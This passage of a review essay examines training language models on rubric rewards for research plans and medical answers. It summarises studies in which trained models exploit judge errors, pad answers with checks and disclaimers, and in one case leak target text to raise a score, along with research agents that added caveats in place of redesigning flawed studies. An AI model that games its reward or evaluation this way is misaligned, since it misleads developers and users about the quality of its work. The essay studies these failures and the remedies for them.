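Low power is usually a matter of degree, so credit that rises with power fits better than a gate. A gate at 80% would give nothing to a study with 79% power, although 80% is only a convention and a smaller trial may be worth running if no more schools will take part. Credit could instead be power divided by 0.8, capped at 1. The original study with 41% power would then earn about half the credit, before allowing for the classes.

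Experts may also disagree about which design is better. Assigning whole classes needs many more pupils than assigning pupils within each class, but it prevents most sharing of the program. A gate on either choice would enforce one side of a reasonable disagreement. Trained reviewers judged some of the planted flaws to be legitimate alternatives, so one rubric writer's opinion isn't enough to call a flaw fatal. Several experts could classify each proposed gate independently, and the rubric could keep only the gates that nearly all of them agree on.

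Simple addition still suits items that each have value on their own. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a topic, the weighted sum beat protocol-level rubrics by 62.9 to 61.1 at the 4B model size. The tutoring rubric could combine the methods by using gates for the teacher and the definition of readiness, sliding credit for power, and a small sum for the pilot test, timetable and data storage.

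## What training on rubric rewards does to research plans

The fourth premise in the case for rubric rewards is that a judge keeps ranking plans accurately as a model learns to score well with that judge. Testing this requires a trained model and a measure of plan quality that was not used to train it.

### What experts thought of the trained plans

The best evidence in favour comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on machine-learning goals for 100 steps. They had 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compare the trained model's plans with the untrained model's on 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

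| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Usefulness overall | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

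This is good evidence that the reward led to plans that experts value, because the experts had no influence on the training. But it covers one field and one trained model, and Goel and colleagues chose a version of the model from before the judge's scores became unreliable. The study therefore shows that the ranking still held after a short period of training.

### Thoroughness and soundness

The soundness question covered both "a more thorough investigation" and robust tests of the hypotheses, so an expert could prefer a plan because it checked more things or because its tests were more robust.

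Suppose one tutoring plan compares two classes with different teachers and adds a motivation survey, a breakdown by age and a follow-up test. Another plan randomly assigns 24 classes and gives them one exam. An expert who focused on robust tests would choose the second plan, while one who focused on thoroughness might choose the first. We can't tell from the 72.5% how often experts focused on either.

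The experts' comments suggest that some of the improvement was real. They noted that the trained model's plans often evaluated implicit parts of the goal more rigorously, while the untrained model's plans were simpler but often were vague or violated a stated constraint. But the trained model's plans lost almost two thirds of the comparisons on feasibility, which was judged by which plan had fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. Some of the extra checks therefore probably added little to the test. On balance, training certainly made the plans more thorough and probably made them somewhat sounder.

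### How well the model judges agreed with the experts

Goel and colleagues consulted experts only once, at the end. They used language models as judges during development and for plans in medicine and the other sciences. To check these judges, they had three leading models compare the same pairs of machine-learning plans that the experts had compared, under similar guidelines. The models' majority verdict matched the experts' in 69.2% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.297, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

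| Judge | Kappa with experts, overall | Kappa with experts, soundness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Gemini agreed with the experts about soundness in 77.3% of cases, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero because both usually chose the trained model. Its verdicts barely helped identify the cases where the experts chose differently. Goel and colleagues argue that noisy verdicts can still reveal an average improvement, though a shared preference for detail would distort the average too.

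The model judges' judgments matter most outside machine learning, where the study had no experts. Training raised the three models' rubric scores for the plans by 12% to 22% in relative terms. But when the models compared plans without a rubric, Claude preferred the trained model's plans in only 29.3% of comparisons on preprints and 28.5% in medicine. GPT-5 preferred them in 55.9% and 60.7%, and Gemini in 64.8% and 69.1%. Since GPT-5 agreed best with the experts in machine learning, training probably improved the plans slightly, but this is uncertain.

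Training in one field also raised scores in others. A model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, and it outscored the preprint-trained model on preprint goals. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what is generally desirable in a plan. But scores would also rise across fields if the models had learned a general habit that judges reward, such as adding specifics.

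### Longer plans, then needless detail

In early experiments, training made the plans much longer. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour length, but longer plans would tend to score higher even with an unbiased judge, because they are more likely to touch on any given criterion. A model that can't see the ten criteria can gain credit by writing a sentence about every standard safeguard, and without a length limit the extra sentences don't lower its score.

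A plan that exceeds 750 words loses a full point, which is the most a perfect plan can earn, though the model can reason for longer before it writes. Within that limit, the model can still make room for another check by cutting the explanation of an important one. That might be part of the reason experts found the trained model's plans less clear.

Goel and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training judge, to score the plans during training. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while independently measured quality stalls or falls. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which they suspect inflated the training judge's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

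A short calculation shows why a judge can be useful early and misleading later. Let *q* be a plan's soundness and *b* the judge's error, so that the reward is *r* = *q* + *b*. If training makes plans more likely in proportion to their advantage, a small update changes average soundness roughly in proportion to

$$\text{Cov}(q, r) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q, b)$$

where the variation is among plans for the same goal. At first the plans differ a lot in quality, so the first term is large. As the worst plans become rare, it shrinks, and more of the remaining difference in reward comes from the judge's errors. Average soundness falls if the plans that gain most from those errors also tend to be less sound, for instance because needless checks take up space that the main comparison needed.

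Scores on one guideline, efficiency in cost and effort, went wrong before the total score did. The training judge scored the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude scored them as decreasingly so. The experts' feasibility ratings support Claude's scores. Those ratings concern plans from step 100, before the totals diverged, so a team that watched only the total would have missed the problem.

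The divergence at step 120 is also only a disagreement between two models. Of the judges, Claude had the preferences that matched the experts' least, and its verdicts on individual criteria matched theirs only slightly better (kappa of 0.13 to 0.16). Experts saw no plans from other steps, so nobody knows at which step the plans were best by human standards.

### Rewarding plans for addressing a criterion

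Goel and colleagues' run without the seven general guidelines was close to a direct test of presence criteria, because the judge only checked whether a plan addressed each criterion. The small Qwen3-4B met 19.8% of criteria in that run.

The full method scored 29.7%, up from 12.0% for the untrained model. Rewarding plans for addressing criteria produced 7.8 points of that 17.7-point gain, and using the general guidelines without any goal-specific criteria did about as well, at 20.9%. The baseline here is 29.7% rather than the 23.3% listed for a run with a penalty for moving far from the original model, because Goel and colleagues describe data filtering as a minor improvement and the run without it scored 28.8%.

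Because the test's grading scheme favoured the full method, Goel and colleagues also had model judges compare the two sets of plans without a rubric. The judges preferred the full method's plans in 69.1% of cases overall and 90.3% on soundness, but only 28.6% on feasibility. This comparison still relies on judges whose views on soundness often matched the experts' poorly. The guidelines probably improve plans, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

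### Smaller gains in PaperGym

Wang and colleagues trained three smaller Qwen3 models with rubric rewards, using the PaperGym rubrics, which cover experiments as well as methods. They also tested adding a self-distillation stage before the training with rubric rewards. That stage brings the word-by-word predictions of a copy of the model that doesn't see the rubric closer to those of a copy that does.

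| Model and test | Untrained | Rubric reward only | Self-distillation, then rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Goel's machine-learning goals | 4.9 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 4B, Goel's machine-learning goals | 13.5 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| 8B, Goel's machine-learning goals | 20.3 | 20.8 | 23.5 |
| 1.7B, PaperGym-Design | 8.6 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| 4B, PaperGym-Design | 13.9 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 8B, PaperGym-Design | 17.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

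On Goel's goals, the rubric reward by itself added less than half a point to any of Wang and colleagues' models. Goel and colleagues had raised a similar 4B model from 12.0% to 21.7%, even with an equally small judge. The two studies used different training rubrics and test judges, and Wang and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the original model ten times higher. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters, but a large gain in one set-up may almost disappear in another.

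Self-distillation helps the model write as if it knew the criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical and science questions, an untrained model earned 65% of the available credit on science questions when it could see the rubric, but only 30% when it couldn't. After training with a weak judge, it reached at most 36% without seeing the rubric. The model could already write most of the required content, and mainly needed to know what to include. A model planning the tutoring study can likewise write "we will assign classes at random", but has to recognize when the claim requires random assignment.

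Another PaperGym result casts doubt on how much the criteria about experiments contributed. Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model using self-distillation alone, once with both kinds of criteria and once with only those about the proposed method. Its score on PaperGym-Design, which tests experimental design, rose from 8.6 to 10.5 with both kinds and to 9.9 with only the method criteria. So roughly 70% of the gain came without any criteria about experiments. The difference between the two versions is small enough that it could be due to chance.

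A language model also compared plans from three versions of the 1.7B model: one trained on PaperGym, one trained on the science questions in RubricHub, and the untrained original. It chose the PaperGym version as the soundest in 57.2% of cases, but the rate was almost the same for every quality, from 54.6% for execution to 58.4% for novelty. The preferences of Goel's experts varied more, from 36.4% to 77.1%. The model judge may have based all its choices on one overall impression, so the 57.2% is weak evidence about soundness in particular.

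### False credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, not research plans, but their experiments separate a judge's mistakes from a rubric's omissions. They used either a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check and calculated what share of these, by weight, three stronger judges all rejected.

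| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge, first to last check | Strong judge, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the science training run with the weak judge, three quarters of the apparent new progress was false by the panel's standards. The strong judge also gave false credit, but the share didn't grow. In medicine, the share rose by a similar amount under the weak judge for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models. These shares may be somewhat inflated because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on a criterion can newly credit it several times. Requiring the panel to be unanimous lowers them.

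These rates look higher than the judges' ordinary accuracy would suggest. On the untrained model's science answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 75.8% of criteria, wrongly gave credit on 19.8% and wrongly refused it on 4.4%. But the 19.8% is a share of all verdicts. If the answers failed about 70% of the criteria, the judge wrongly passed about 28% of those failures. New credit also excludes what the model already did correctly, so mistakes make up a larger share of it. For the strong judge, false credit made up only 5.5% of all science verdicts but at least 19% of new credit. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how much of the later improvement will be real.

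The judges made the three kinds of error described earlier: they credited compound criteria that were only partly met, credited content that wasn't stated, and matched text to criteria too loosely. The proportions of these errors hardly changed during training, so the model exploited more cases of the same mistakes. In a research plan, each kind of error would let a model skip some of the work. If a fixed marking scheme is enough to earn the credit, the model needn't also hide pupils' classes from the markers. If the judge assumes that an effect size has a source, the model needn't find evidence for it. And if the judge accepts "robust statistical methods" as an analysis that allows for differences between classes, the same phrase will earn credit in almost any plan.

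In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit for a criterion, to remove everything that met it but leave general statements in place. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. The equivalent for the tutoring study would be to delete the random assignment, keep "a fair comparison is essential in school research", and still get credit for the comparison. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the content it was meant to delete, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

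Training still improved performance despite the false credit. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even with an accurate judge, training on rubric rewards may not produce better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. In science, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

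After training, the medical model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Most of the rubric's weight was on criteria that check whether an answer includes something, and the model met 42.5% of these after training, up from 27.6%. It met 49.6% of the criteria about errors or unwanted content, down slightly from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add.

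The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral, because judges had instructions to count false claims, mark down padding, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller disagreement. The result still shows that the training rubric gave too little weight to qualities that matter in a medical answer.

Research plans haven't shown the full pattern. Goel's experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, perhaps because of the word limit, the general guidelines and early stopping. But their ratings do show part of the pattern, since the trained model did best on meeting requirements and worst on feasibility.

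In the medical answers, the number of false claims grew with the total number of claims, and something similar could happen with safeguards in research plans. If each safeguard has a 10% chance of being wrong for the design, a plan with five has a 41% chance of at least one mistake, and a plan with 12 has a 72% chance. Many mistakes would be harmless, but an unsuitable main analysis could ruin the study.

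### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with a stronger judge instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a stronger judge costs more, since training needs a verdict on every answer. A developer training its most capable model may also have no stronger model to use as a judge. Goel and colleagues say that experts would then have to do the checking that Claude did in their study.

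Stopping early is cheaper, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training reward doesn't help, because it peaked at or near the end of every run that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. They propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how probable the same model finds each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

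The logarithms are averages per token. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the value correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the value's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the peak of the training reward.

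This signal doesn't reveal what the rubric omits. In medicine with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. To choose when to stop training based on soundness, a developer still needs a measure of soundness from outside the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria. If *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

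$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The same criteria apply to every answer in a group, so the rewards remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to other questions every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for the 8B model:

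| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have helped more than continuing with dropout, so dropout is mainly useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. In medicine, the smallest model gained nothing from dropping half the criteria. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where Yang and colleagues tried it.

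Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are similar, because one may remain to reward the same thing after another is removed. If two criteria both reward the same phrase about fair comparisons, and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores further in both fields at every model size. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ, finished at 27.0% in medicine, below ordinary training.

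Randomly dropping criteria during training doesn't prevent a plan from making up for a decisive flaw with points on minor items. In the earlier example, the confounded tutoring plan fails one decisive criterion out of ten, and the randomized plan omits three practical items. If each step keeps five criteria, the confounded plan scores higher in 68% of the possible selections, the plans tie in 26%, and the randomized plan scores higher in 6%. A rubric that uses a gate for the confound should apply it at every step.

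### Revising criteria during training

MetaRubric changes both the verdicts and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content, and the answer gets the lowest of the three scores. If a criterion requires equal practice time, a plan that never states the comparison class's practice time should get no credit, however fair the comparison sounds.

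After each training stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often. It can also reword ambiguous criteria. In Fan and Yoon's example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location". A rubric for the tutoring study might similarly change "accounts for differences between teachers" to "does not assign a different teacher to each group". The method accepts new wording only if it brings the verdicts closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged.

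| HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Fixed rubric, ordinary algorithm | Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric gained 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary training, but changing the algorithm produced most of that gain for two models and slightly more than the full gain for the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, removing the rewording and reweighting lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the checks for content and evidence lowered it by 1.2.

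Fan and Yoon also retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the finished rubric. It scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary training with the original rubric. So most of the benefit probably came from adjusting the criteria as the model's errors changed. A developer couldn't get the same benefit by refining a rubric in one project and reusing it in the next.

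The method also pairs each question with a version that changes one relevant fact, and adjusts the rubric to match. This could suit research plans well, because the right control depends on the claim. If one goal were to test whether the tutoring program raises scores and its partner were to test whether the program's feedback does, a model that always proposed the same control group would fail one of them. But Fan and Yoon tested the idea only on medical tasks, and their revisions preserve the rubric's existing requirements, so rewording a rubric that has no criterion about teachers won't add one.

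### Negative criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize particular faults, but they haven't tested the effect. Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics already include penalties, give some reason for caution. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on it with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the reward rose while a panel of stronger judges gave the answers lower scores. A penalty works only if the judge detects the fault, and a missed penalty raises the reward just as false credit does.

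A model can also avoid a penalty by omitting the detail that would trigger it. If the rubric subtracts points when each group has its own teacher, the judge has nothing to penalize in a plan that never says who teaches the classes. The rubric would also need a criterion that requires the plan to name the teacher of each class.

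## Whether plans that score well hold up when carried out

The fifth premise in the case for rubric rewards is that a design that looks sound on paper will also be sound in practice. Suppose the school fixes the tutoring plan by randomly assigning 24 classes, giving the comparison classes equal practice and defining readiness in advance. The study could still fail to test the program if half the pupils stop logging in during the third week.

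### Flaws that a reader of the plan can't find

| Failure | In the tutoring study | Cheapest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure doesn't vary | Nearly every pupil scores above 95% on the exam, so the program can't raise scores | Look at last year's marks |
| An assumption about the data is false | The school never recorded the earlier marks that the analysis needs | Ask for a sample of the records |
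| The manipulation fails | Pupils stop using the program | Try it with one class for a month |
| Participants leave unevenly | Weaker pupils in the program classes miss the exam | Run the study |

The school could discover the first two failures without an experiment. A judge could too if it had access to the records, but not from the plan alone. A rubric could also reward plans that prepare for failures, for example by promising to record each pupil's hours on the program and to draw no conclusion about its teaching if hardly anyone used it.

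### Ideas that experts carried out

The most direct evidence on how carrying out an idea changes its score comes from the 43 projects that Si and colleagues commissioned for their 2025 study. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote 19, all about new ways to prompt language models. Each researcher chose a topic and carried out a randomly assigned idea on it without knowing its source. Experts had scored the ideas before the projects began, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the sources, scored the finished papers and code out of 10.

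| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas fell by one to two points on every measure after they were carried out, while the human ideas fell noticeably only on the overall score. Stricter reviewing after execution can't easily explain the difference, because the same reviewers assessed both groups. The human ideas scored higher after execution, but that lead could be due to chance when each idea is treated as a single data point.

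Scores given to the proposed ideas were also poor predictors of which would do well when carried out. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For the overall score, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. These figures are imprecise, since a correlation of −0.09 among 24 ideas is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3.

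Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that a method would work, and they could not have learned otherwise by reading more carefully. But reviewers of the finished projects also complained about missing baselines and unsuitable measures, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some of the apparent gap between how plans are judged beforehand and how they turn out therefore comes from uncritical reading, which a good rubric might reduce.

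Other problems appeared when researchers tried to follow the instructions. One of the model's ideas called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the social information its test required. The researchers dropped all three datasets. They made about three changes per project, and in a few projects they added stronger baselines. In six of the model's ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six didn't alter the conclusions. The final scores are therefore for partly repaired designs, and some of the original ones would have done worse.

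The study is only indirect evidence about soundness. Reviewers scored soundness after execution but not before, and "effectiveness" meant beating other methods, so a sound test of a bad idea would score poorly on it. The scores given before execution were experts' general ratings, not rubric scores. A rubric might predict results better, but nobody has shown that it does.

*HindSight* (2026) tests ideas without carrying them out, by checking whether they resemble research published later. Ideas that a model judge rated as more feasible were somewhat more likely to match later work (a correlation of 0.25), and those it rated as more novel were less likely to (−0.29). The novelty result is hard to interpret, because an original idea is less likely to resemble anyone else's. A match also doesn't show that a design is sound, since researchers sometimes publish unsound studies.

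### Selecting ideas by their results

Besides training a model on results, Si and colleagues (2026) used them to guide an evolutionary search. A model was given the results of earlier ideas, then varied the successful ones and proposed new ones. On the mathematics task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a graduate course. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. Carrying out ideas is useful when the measured result is itself the goal.

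Even then, the score can be misleading. During development, models several times changed the network in a way that leaked the text it was supposed to predict, which would improve the score without improving the network. Si and colleagues prevented this by fixing the evaluation code. They didn't test whether the winning ideas worked on other datasets or at larger scales.

An idea's reward also depended on which model implemented it. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. In training, an idea whose code failed received zero, the same as a worthless idea, which created an incentive to propose whatever was easiest to implement.

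Predicting results takes less work than producing them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%. Guessing should give about 50%, well above the starting accuracy, so part of the gain may come from fixing something other than poor judgment, such as unusable answers.

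*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested similar predictions on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge from earlier experiments improved the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27 for new changes in the same setting. This knowledge could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. A judge of research plans might also benefit from records of failed designs and why they failed.

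*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses such a predictor as the reward for training a model to propose experiments, so scoring a proposal takes one model call instead of a training run. But training can exploit errors in the predictor's predictions, just as it exploits errors in a rubric judge's scores. The predictor also estimates how much a change will help, which is different from whether an experiment would test the change well. A school that wants to know whether tutoring works, for example, needs a design that would also show if it doesn't.

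### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

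The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. Authors of the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Some objections concerned poor writing and a lack of originality, but many were methodological:

| Objection | Could a reader of the plan have raised it? |
|---|---|
| The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it | Yes, the measure is potentially circular |
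| It compared trait directions with random ones, but not with the effect of training on general instructions | Yes, a control is missing |
| It hand-picked five traits, and the results didn't extend to ten | The choice, but not the failure to extend |
| It used small training texts and never produced the harmful behaviour it meant to study | The size, but not the failure |
| It tried a few internal signals for detecting errors, then concluded that none could help | Only if the plan said what a failure would prove |
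| It relied mainly on artificial changes to the data, and its detector did much worse on real ones | The choice, but not the drop |

Most of these problems were at least partly visible in the design. The harder problem for a rubric reward is that the agents made many of the decisive choices after they had started, so a good score for the opening plan wouldn't have covered them. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents then abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the study of tabular data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours.

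Model reviewers raised many of the same objections during the work, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never started over with a better design. Their own review system never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show that it could recognize a good one.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models may do better. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures, but that agent did find a dataset with real changes.

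### Piloting a design on simulated people

A pilot study is a small trial run that lets researchers fix problems before the main study. It can miss problems that affect few people. If 10% of participants misread a question, a pilot with six people has only a 47% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>). With 50 people, the chance is over 99%, but recruiting them costs more.

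Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, describe a system that uses simulated participants for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns a draft study into a list of questions and creates 50 fictional people from the intended population, with different ages, jobs and backgrounds.
2. A second model answers each question as each person, and the system keeps the reasoning that precedes the answer.
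3. A critic reads the reasoning for signs that people understood a question differently, and lists errors in the design and missing questions.
4. The researcher accepts, rejects or comments on each criticism, and a model revises the design.

The simulated people's answers matter little in themselves. One survey question asked how often people had recently encountered content made or modified by AI. A simulated person who knew little about AI answered "not sure", while one who knew a lot answered "often" because they expected to be good at spotting it. Both were describing their ability to recognize AI content, which the question was not meant to measure.

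Hazra and colleagues compared the system with a six-person pilot and with a language model that critiqued the design without a simulation. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The averages were 2.44 for the system, 2.31 for the model alone and 1.53 for the pilot. The system found 49 important errors that the model alone missed, and missed 11 that the model found. But the system used Claude Opus 4.8 as its critic, while the model-only comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, so the simulation may not explain all of the difference.

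Twelve researchers also tried the system on their own studies. In one, a survey of women in Ethiopia about digital finance, the system flagged that women who had said they owned no phone were later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher's team had recently found and fixed this problem in the field. Overall, though, the researchers lowered the severity of a criticism four times as often as they raised it.

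The researchers who worked in India and Ethiopia doubted that the simulated people resembled real ones. Hazra and colleagues reply that the resemblance isn't necessary, because a question that people can read in several ways is defective whoever points it out. That is a good defence of using simulations to find ambiguous wording, but not of using them to predict how people behave. Their survey included an experiment in which some participants read that a system for labelling AI content makes mistakes. A model processes every word of such a warning, so a simulation can't show how many people would skip it.

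Simulated pupils could similarly reveal that a question on the readiness test is confusing. They couldn't show that real pupils get bored in the third week, share the program with friends or miss the exam. They also couldn't show how much real scores vary or whether the program teaches anything, so the school would still need a pilot with real pupils.

### Striking results from unsound designs

Actual results seem like the obvious remedy for a judge's mistakes, but a confounded experiment can run smoothly and produce an impressive finding. The two tutoring designs show what happens if a significant benefit earns the reward. With the same assumptions about differences between classes as before, these are the chances of such a result:

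| | Two classes | 24 randomized classes |
|---|---|---|
| The program does nothing | 19% | 2.5% |
| The program raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations | 48% | About 80% |

If a model proposes tests of many programs and fewer than about a third of the programs work, the two-class design earns more reward on average than the randomized one. It also uses fewer classes, with 12 two-class studies needing as many as one randomized study. If the program does nothing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of those 12 studies will appear to show a benefit, so rewarding the most striking result would teach the model to run many bad studies.

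Rewarding any clear result, positive or negative, wouldn't solve this, since two very large classes would give a clear but confounded answer. The reward would need to depend on whether the answer is true, which is usually what the researchers are trying to find out. Training could use questions that larger studies have already settled and reward plans whose results agree with the known answer. Unsound plans would sometimes agree by luck, but over many questions they should agree less often than sound ones. But such questions are scarce, and a model may remember the answers.

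### What a decisive study would measure

To test the fifth premise directly, researchers would score a set of plans with a rubric, carry them out, and check whether the higher-scoring plans produced more reliable findings. A rubric reward ranks plans for the same goal, so they would need several plans for each goal, including low-scoring ones and some from late in training. The people doing the experiments shouldn't know the scores. They should follow each plan as written and record any change they can't avoid.

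One outcome to measure is whether the finding replicates, meaning that an independent team gets a compatible result. This isn't enough by itself, because a result caused by a confound can replicate too. If the school repeats the two-class study with the same teachers, the better teacher's class will probably score higher again. The second team should therefore use a larger sample and a different design that removes the suspected confounds. Null results should count as findings, or the study would favour plans that produce false positives.

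The other outcome is whether the finding passes an expert audit. The auditors would see the plan, the data and a record of the work, but not the rubric score. They should judge what each possible result would prove before learning which one occurred, so that a striking finding can't influence them. The analysis would test whether the rubric score predicts replication and passing the audit better than the plan's length or a single overall mark from the same judge does.

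Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between rubric scores and a measure of reliability, with 80% power, takes about 85 plans, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. At the roughly $2,700 per project that Si and colleagues paid in 2025, 194 projects would cost about $520,000 before any replications or audits. Agents could reduce the cost of experiments that run on a computer, but if they changed direction as often as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the results would partly reflect the agents' judgment instead of the quality of the plans.

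As a cheaper first step, researchers could take published experiments that other teams have already tried to replicate, rewrite the methods as plans without the results, and test whether rubric scores predict which findings replicated. They would have to choose replications published after the judge's training data ends, because otherwise the judge might recognize a well-known failed replication and score the design lower for that reason.
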